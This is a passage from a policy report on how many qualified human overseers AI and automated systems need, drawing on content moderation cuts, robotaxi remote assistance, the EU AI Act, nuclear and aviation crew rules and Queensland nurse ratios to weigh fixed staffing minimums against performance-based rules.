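The Communication Workers Union accused TikTok of putting "corporate greed" before the safety of workers and the public. The union's technology officer, John Chadfield, said many employees considered the AI "hastily developed and immature", and noted that they were about to vote on union recognition (DESIblitz). In October 2025 the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to TikTok about its UK safety staffing.

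The cuts later spread to other countries. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers as the two companies turned to AI and moved part of the work elsewhere.

TikTok says that software makes more than 97% of its video removals. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the company removed over 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, so up to 5.6 million removals involved a person. Lynda Ouazar, a former moderator, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software misses. The 97% figure covers only videos that TikTok removed, so it does not show how much the software misses.

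In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside contractors to moderate content and use more advanced AI, once the AI consistently outperformed its existing methods (Meta, 2026). In early tests, the AI caught twice as much sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also covered languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. Recruiting moderators for all the languages the AI covered would be slow and expensive.

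By June, AI had taken over more than half of the requests that people used to review, and Meta planned to raise this to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, adds that insiders expected the change to save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied this and cited quality, saying that in its tests the AI made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

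Some employees objected that the change was too fast. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight. In July, Constantin reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) that the AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. Yet Meta had promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people would make the final decision on such appeals. The report and the promise can both be true if few appeals reach a person.

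Meta's overall figures show no fall in quality so far. In the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. At the end of June 2026, the figures were about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, and the amount of harmful content that remained was broadly stable (Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026)). But these are Meta's own averages across all its methods, so quality could have declined in one language or type of content without changing them much. They also cannot show what would have happened if the reviewers had stayed.

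Future quality may depend on the reviewers who remain. Meta trained the models partly on decisions people made in appeals. With fewer people deciding cases, the company will have fewer examples of new slang or new kinds of fraud.

X is often cited as a warning against cutting safety staff. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that slurs against gay men rose by 58% and slurs against transgender people by 62% after Elon Musk took over the platform and cut its safety teams. Musk also reinstated banned accounts and loosened moderation, so the rise cannot be attributed to the staff cuts alone.

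### When fewer overseers are an improvement

If cars need help half as often, a company can cut staff without making any car wait longer. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had substantially reduced requests for help per mile, and that it would adjust its staffing as this continued. A rule that prevented such cuts would make companies pay for staff they no longer needed.

A company may also save more lives by spending money on the technology than on overseers. Waymo reported 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. Suppose human drivers have 20 such crashes per 100 million miles and robotaxis have two. If extra overseers made the service so expensive that a tenth of those miles went back to human drivers, the human drivers would have two crashes on those miles. The overseers would then have to prevent every remaining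 robotaxi crash to keep the total at two.

This argument is weaker when oversight is cheap. Doubling Waymo's assistants would add 88 cents to a $20 fare, a rise of 4.4%, which would probably not drive away a tenth of its passengers. Some of those who left would also take a bus instead of a car. And a company that saves on overseers does not have to spend the savings on safety.

### Telling an efficiency from a cut in safety

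Before and after a change in staffing, a robotaxi company could track these measures:

| Measure | If the system has improved | If the company has stretched its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles | Fall | Stay the same or rise |
| Longest waits for help | Stay the same or shorten | Lengthen |
| Correct answers to planted requests | Stay the same or rise | Fall |
| Blocked roads per million miles | Stay the same or fall | Rise |

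Long waits and wrong answers are far more common than serious crashes, so they can reveal a problem within weeks. The company should count every request, including those the car resolves while waiting. Otherwise it could lower its figures by answering more slowly.

Moderation platforms have to estimate how many harmful posts they leave up as well as how many posts they remove by mistake. Social Media Today points out that a platform makes fewer mistakes if it enforces its rules less. If it goes from a million removals at 90% precision to 500,000 at 92%, wrongful removals fall from 100,000 to 40,000, but correct removals also fall, from 900,000 to 460,000.

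A company must measure how much harmful content its users see in the same way throughout, because a change in measurement can look like a large change in safety. In late 2025 the estimated share of Instagram views showing nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they worked.

A platform could get the clearest evidence of the cuts' effect by introducing them first in randomly chosen queues and keeping the old staffing in the others. Independent reviewers who did not know which queue a post came from could then check posts from both groups. If the old system misses 20% of violations and the new one misses 25%, about 1,100 known violations in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The platform would need a sample of this size for each language in which it wanted to detect such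 a decline.

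## Whether regulators should set staffing and qualification minimums

A company that bears only part of the harm from poor oversight tends to employ too few overseers. The robotaxi company in the earlier example employed six instead of eight, and a legal minimum of eight would require it to employ two more.

Fines or compensation claims could also close the gap, and would leave staffing decisions to the people who know the system best. But they work poorly when accidents are rare, when the company could go bankrupt, or when nobody can prove that a missing overseer caused the harm.

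Customers can't put much pressure on robotaxi companies either, because most of them keep their staffing figures secret. Mandatory disclosure would inform customers, but it would do little for people who aren't customers, such as a bus passenger stuck behind a stalled robotaxi.

Competition can also push staffing down, because a company that cuts overseers can charge less and its rivals may have to follow. A minimum protects careful companies because their rivals have to meet it too. The pressure is strongest where labour is a large part of the cost, as in content moderation, and weaker for remote assistance, which by the earlier estimate costs Waymo less than a dollar per trip.

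### Five kinds of rule

These arguments support some kind of rule, but not necessarily a fixed number of people. Regulators have at least five options:

| Rule | Example | How an inspector can check it | How a company can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount or ratio | China's guideline of at most three driverless taxis per remote safety worker | Compare login records with the number of vehicles in service | Count people who are on a break or doing other work |
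| Personal qualification | Germany's technical qualification for supervisors of driverless vehicles | Examine certificates | Let one qualified person sign for unqualified colleagues |
| Required performance | California's 30-second limit for answering emergency services | Read call logs and hold unannounced drills | Answer at once, then put the caller on hold |
| Staffing case | A plan that a US nuclear plant must justify to its regulator | Have experts examine the assumptions and tests | Assume mild emergencies, or change the system after approval |
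| Disclosure | The EU's reports on content moderators for each language | Compare the reports with payroll records | Choose flattering definitions or averages |

A staffing ratio is the easiest rule to check, but it is only loosely related to safety. A performance requirement is closer to what the public needs, provided it covers accuracy as well as speed. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin could have met any limit on response time.

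Qualification rules, such as requiring an engineering degree, may leave fewer people on duty by raising wages. A company that spends $300 an hour on overseers can employ ten at $30 or six at $50. The experiments on training also suggest that a credential is a poor substitute for testing people on the job itself.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on requiring overseers to be qualified, but it does not name a specific qualification. Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, must assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The system's maker must design it so that these people can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

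The Act sets no minimum number of overseers for a system, no limit on their hours and no deadline for their responses, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. An employer could assign one trained recruiter to review 50 rejected job applications a day, or 5,000, which would leave less than six seconds for each. A regulator could argue that a recruiter with that workload lacks proper support, but the Act gives no figure to settle the dispute.

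The one exception applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. The Act does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer, a factor that made a difference in some of Cymek's experiments.

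These duties do not cover most of the overseers described in the earlier sections. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and public benefits, but not content moderation or algorithmic trading. Cars, aircraft and trains come under their own safety laws. Only a few articles of the Act apply to them, and the article on deployers is not one of these.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved machinery into the same group. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery law, and the amendment lists the articles whose content the Commission must carry over. The list includes the articles on system design and incident reporting, but not the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers.

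The amendment also delayed the duties on high-risk systems, following a Commission proposal from November 2025:

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

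A separate duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025 to every organisation that makes or deploys AI, whatever the risk. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support staff in learning about it, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, describes this as a shift from a duty of result to a duty of effort. An introductory course may be enough to comply, but it would be weak protection against automation complacency, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

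Technical standards do not fill the gap. The European standards for high-risk systems were late, which was one reason for the delay. Even when they are ready, they will legally show only that a system's design complies, not that a deployer has enough staff. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI within an organisation, requires a company to determine what competence its staff need, make sure they have it and keep evidence. It sets no ratio of overseers to systems, so a company could be certified with one overseer for ten systems or for 1,000.

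The amendment requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the deployer's duties, which may provide more detail. They could at least explain how to calculate a reasonable workload, although they would not be binding.

### The same ratio for two fleets

Lawmakers who want something more definite might cap the supervision ratio at 40 vehicles per overseer. Suppose a company runs 400 shuttles on a private campus and another runs 400 taxis in a city. Each has ten overseers on duty, and each request takes one minute, but the taxis request help more often. Erlang C, the queueing formula from earlier, gives these results for an ordinary day:

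| | Campus shuttles | City taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per vehicle | One every 4 hours | One every 45 minutes |
| Work for the overseers | 100 minutes an hour | 533 minutes an hour |
| Utilisation | 17% | 89% |
| Requests that wait | About 1 in 100,000 | 64% |
| Requests that wait over a minute | Practically none | 21%, or about 112 an hour |
| Where vehicles wait | Parking bays | Traffic lanes |

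The shuttle company could manage with five overseers, and only 3% of requests would have to wait. The taxi company needs 15 to bring the share down to 4%. The cap of 40 would make the shuttle company pay for five unnecessary posts, at a total cost of about $1.3 million a year. The taxi company could obey the law and still leave more than 100 cars an hour standing in traffic for over a minute.

The shuttle company's extra overseers would be useful in an emergency. If a power cut stopped 100 shuttles at once, ten overseers would clear the queue in ten minutes, while five would take 20. But passengers in parking bays can probably wait the extra ten minutes, so this is a weak reason to require ten overseers.

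Ratios also become outdated quickly. If better software halved the taxis' requests, the original ten overseers would be busy only 44% of the time, and a law requiring 15 would waste money. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by letting an agency revise the number or giving it an expiry date.

Regulators could limit the share of time operators are busy, for example to 70% of any hour, instead of the number of vehicles each operator oversees. The required headcount would then rise and fall with the work. But a company could reduce the measured work by programming its cars to request help less often in uncertain situations, so regulators would also have to check how often the cars made wrong decisions without help.

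### Fewer operators for a nuclear plant

American nuclear regulation has moved from setting a fixed minimum to having applicants justify their own staffing levels. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a plant needed one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. In 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a higher minimum for each shift, based on the large reactors of the time. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) acknowledges that these numbers could be too high or too low for newer designs.

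NuScale designed a plant in which one control room runs up to 12 small reactors. The 1983 rule would have required an operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, or up to 12 people. NuScale first proposed six licensed operators for the whole plant and tested that crew size on a simulator in 2016. After the NRC accepted that plan, NuScale sought approval for three.

NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021), which includes the NRC's evaluation, describes the second test, held in May 2019. Two crews of three each went through three new emergencies:

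1. A reactor leaked coolant, and the simulation made core damage unavoidable whatever the crew did.
2. One reactor had a severe failure while another also had problems.
3. A fault affected all the reactors, and the crew had to shut them down manually.

The participants had received 380 hours of classroom and simulator training for an earlier test and 34 more for this one. They completed every task except one administrative job, which a crew put aside to deal with a fault. Workload averaged 13 to 21 on a scale of 0 to 100, depending on the position, and peaked at 80 for a supervisor in the emergency that nobody could resolve. Participants scored 90% to 100% on questions about the state of the plant.

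The simulator results alone are weak evidence. If all six trials count as passes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The participants also knew they were in a test, so the results are a poor guide to attention during a quiet night shift.

The design of the plant was a stronger reason to approve the smaller crew. Operators do not have to act in the accidents the plant is designed to withstand. In rarer accidents with several failures, only two actions matter, and one person can do either from the control room. In the most urgent case NuScale analysed for its first test, the crew had about 90 minutes to add water.

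The NRC approved the plan in May 2021, 11 months after NuScale submitted it, but made the approval depend on these features. A plant whose operators must do more cannot use the plan without further analysis. NRC staff raised this issue when they learned NuScale intended to increase each reactor's output from 50 to 60 megawatts. The plan also assumes that other people handle refuelling, firefighting and calls to outside agencies during an emergency.

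A smaller crew reduces total staffing by more than the number of positions cut, because the NRC's criteria for large plants call for enough licensed staff to fill five shift rotations. By that standard, 12 operators at the controls would require 60 employees, while a crew of three requires 15.

NuScale's approval is a counterexample to the objection that minimums block safer designs. The company had to justify an exception to the old rule, but the rule did not stop it. The NRC has had a procedure for such requests since 2005, when *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues) set out how to judge them.

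Since 29 April 2026, developers have also been able to choose a new set of rules for commercial reactors, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. These rules set no standard number of operators. If a plant depends on operators to limit the harm from an accident, its owner must show through analysis that their proposed number, positions and qualifications are sufficient. If the plant can limit the harm without them, the owner must still have someone monitor the reactors continuously.

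The new rules leave headcount flexible but set strict requirements for expertise. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires every plant to give its operators access to someone, on or off site, who knows the plant and has a professional engineer's licence or a degree in engineering or physical science. A robotaxi company could likewise have one engineer on call for dozens of assistants, instead of requiring every assistant to be an engineer, as German law nearly does.

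Nuclear operators also have to keep practising. To keep a power-reactor licence active, they must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. Anyone who falls short has to work 40 hours under supervision before returning. A similar rule would suit reserve staff whom a robotaxi company calls in only during blackouts, because they are likely to be out of practice when called.

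But software changes faster than a power plant. An 11-month review is of little use to a company that updates its cars every few weeks, and no regulator could examine every employer that uses hiring software in such detail. A staffing case for AI would have to specify which changes require a new test, much as the NRC did for NuScale. An update that changes how a car responds to dark traffic lights might require one, but a new seat-belt reminder would not.

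### Two pilots in an airliner

Large airliners must have at least two pilots. Manufacturers and airlines have considered letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, and eventually having only one pilot on board.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, ran a research project to find out whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the risks of extended minimum-crew operations and single-pilot operations. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the project concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot was as safe as two with today's cockpits.

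A lone pilot may fall ill or become drowsy, and has nobody to catch mistakes. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that current cockpit technology could not adequately reduce these risks. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, also cites workload and security, and doubts that anyone could ever make the risks tolerable. The pilots it represents have jobs at stake, but the finding AFM reports supports its view of today's aircraft.

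The project did not show that single-pilot flights would cause more accidents. The two-pilot rule remains because anyone who wants to change it has to prove that the alternative is equally safe. This burden of proof makes sense for airliners, which have an excellent safety record with two pilots. It makes less sense where the current system is dangerous, as with human drivers on ordinary roads. If regulators had required robotaxi companies to prove their staffing perfect before starting, they might have prolonged the greater danger from human drivers.

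Even a strict staffing minimum can change when the evidence changes. Many airliners once carried a flight engineer as a third crew member. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly a new generation of jets without one, and airlines gradually stopped employing flight engineers.

Part of the argument for two pilots also applies to AI. If the only coordinator on a night shift faints while 100 drones are in the air, nobody can respond. A minimum of two people per control room would prevent this, and unlike a ratio of staff to drones, it would not become outdated as the drones improved. The minimum would cost a small company much more per drone than a large one, so regulators might let small companies share a backup centre.

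Requiring a second person in the room would provide cover when someone is ill or absent, but it would not guarantee attention, as the experiments on people monitoring in pairs showed. The company would still need planted faults or other tests to check whether both people were watching.

### Two people on a train

The evidence for a second crew member on trains is weaker. When the US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, it acknowledged that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, and a court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. In 2024 the agency adopted a rule that generally requires two people but lets railways apply to use one if they submit a risk assessment.

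The best-known accident with a one-person crew is the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The driver had parked an oil train for the night without setting enough handbrakes. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Canada then required at least two people on trains carrying dangerous goods. But its Transportation Safety Board could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. The NTSB's finding about the lack of a second person in Uber's test car was similarly limited.

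After a disaster, a headcount rule is attractive because it is simple and visible. Before recommending one, investigators should ask what the additional person would have done. In the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster, a colleague might have noticed that too few handbrakes had been set, but a proper brake test or a device that stops a runaway train would have addressed the danger more directly.

A second railway worker also does physical jobs that remote assistants cannot, such as inspecting a stopped train or clearing a blocked crossing. A city worried about stalled robotaxis may therefore gain more from a rule on how quickly a field worker must reach a car than from a rule on the number of remote assistants.

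### Nurse ratios in Queensland

The best evidence that a staffing minimum can save lives comes from hospitals. In July 2016 the Australian state of Queensland began requiring an average of at least one nurse for every four patients on morning and afternoon shifts and one for every seven at night. The law covered medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals.

Matthew McHugh, Linda Aiken and colleagues evaluated the law in *The Lancet* in 2021. They compared the 27 hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients but did not have to meet the ratios. They linked data on about 232,000 patients in 2016 and 257,000 in 2018 to death records, and surveyed nurses about how many patients each had.

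| Change from 2016 to 2018, adjusted for differences between patients | Hospitals under the law | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death within 30 days | 11% lower | 7% higher (could be chance) |
| Odds of readmission within 7 days | No change | 6% higher |

Stays also became shorter in both groups, but more so in the hospitals covered by the law. In hospitals that reduced the number of patients per nurse by one, the odds of death fell by about 7%. The researchers estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the additional nurses.

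The government did not choose the 27 hospitals at random, so other improvements there could explain part of the difference. The link between the changes in staffing and deaths makes the law a more plausible cause, although the confidence interval for that link only narrowly excludes no effect. Compliance also seems to have been incomplete. Of the 36 hospitals across the two groups with reliable staffing data, 21 still had more than 4.5 patients per nurse in 2018, down from 30.

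These results apply best to overseers who always have work waiting. A nurse with four patients can spend more time with each than a nurse with six, and a content moderator with a shorter queue can read more carefully. A remote assistant who is already idle for more than half the shift would gain little from another colleague. If the shuttle company in the earlier example went from ten overseers to 20, waits would hardly fall and the overseers could get more bored.

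Patients' needs also change slowly compared with software, so a ratio of one to four can remain reasonable for years.

Other regulators could copy Queensland's evaluation of its nurse-to-patient ratio more easily than the ratio itself. Researchers could measure the law's effect because hospitals record every death and readmission. A state that introduced a staffing minimum for robotaxis could first apply it in some cities, then compare waiting times, wrong answers and blocked roads there with those in other cities.

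### A floor that companies can lower

A fixed minimum costs little to enforce and applies equally to every company. It works best when the task is stable, when nobody can measure performance well, or when there is no time to recover from a mistake. Requiring a safety driver in every early test car is a good example.

For systems that improve quickly, a regulator could set a cautious default staffing ratio and let companies with good results go below it. The US takes a similar approach to train crews. Proposed US drone rules and California's new robotaxi law also tie staffing to what an operation needs, but neither starts from a default ratio.

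Suppose the default for a new robotaxi service is one overseer for every 20 cars, and a company with 400 cars wants to move from 20 overseers to ten. The regulator could require it to do the following:

1. Run the smaller team in part of the city for three months, with reserve staff ready to join.
2. Answer at least 99% of requests within 30 seconds, including at the busiest hours.
3. Keep the share of correct answers to planted requests at least as high as before.
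4. Pass unannounced drills in which a quarter of the fleet requests help at once.

Ordinary requests would quickly provide enough data. If 300 independent requests in a row get a timely answer, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are late. A fleet that makes 100 requests an hour reaches that number in three hours, so the trial has to last longer mainly to include storms, holidays and large events.

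Evidence about emergencies takes much longer to collect. Thirty successful drills in a row only show that the failure rate is probably below 10%. A regulator should therefore also examine what happens when the overseers fail. A failure rate of 10% may be tolerable if the cars can clear the road without help, as NuScale's reactors can cool themselves without operators, but not if the cars stop on level crossings.

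The company could evade the test by assigning its best staff to the trial or by limiting the service to easy streets. The regulator can make this harder by choosing the shifts and districts itself and by continuing the planted requests after approval. It should also receive the raw logs, because average performance can look safe even when one hour was dangerous.

Permission to use the smaller team should end when the conditions it was based on change. If the company added motorway driving, it would have to return to one overseer for every 20 cars until it passed again. The same would apply if late answers or mistakes exceeded the limit for, say, two months in a row. The company would have to keep enough trained people available to restore the larger team, which would reduce the savings but also provide a reserve for the next blackout.

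Such a system gives companies a reason to share data they now keep secret, since those that refuse must keep the larger team. However, the regulator needs enough staff to read the logs and run the drills. If it doesn't have them, a fixed minimum with a review date is safer than a flexible one that nobody checks.
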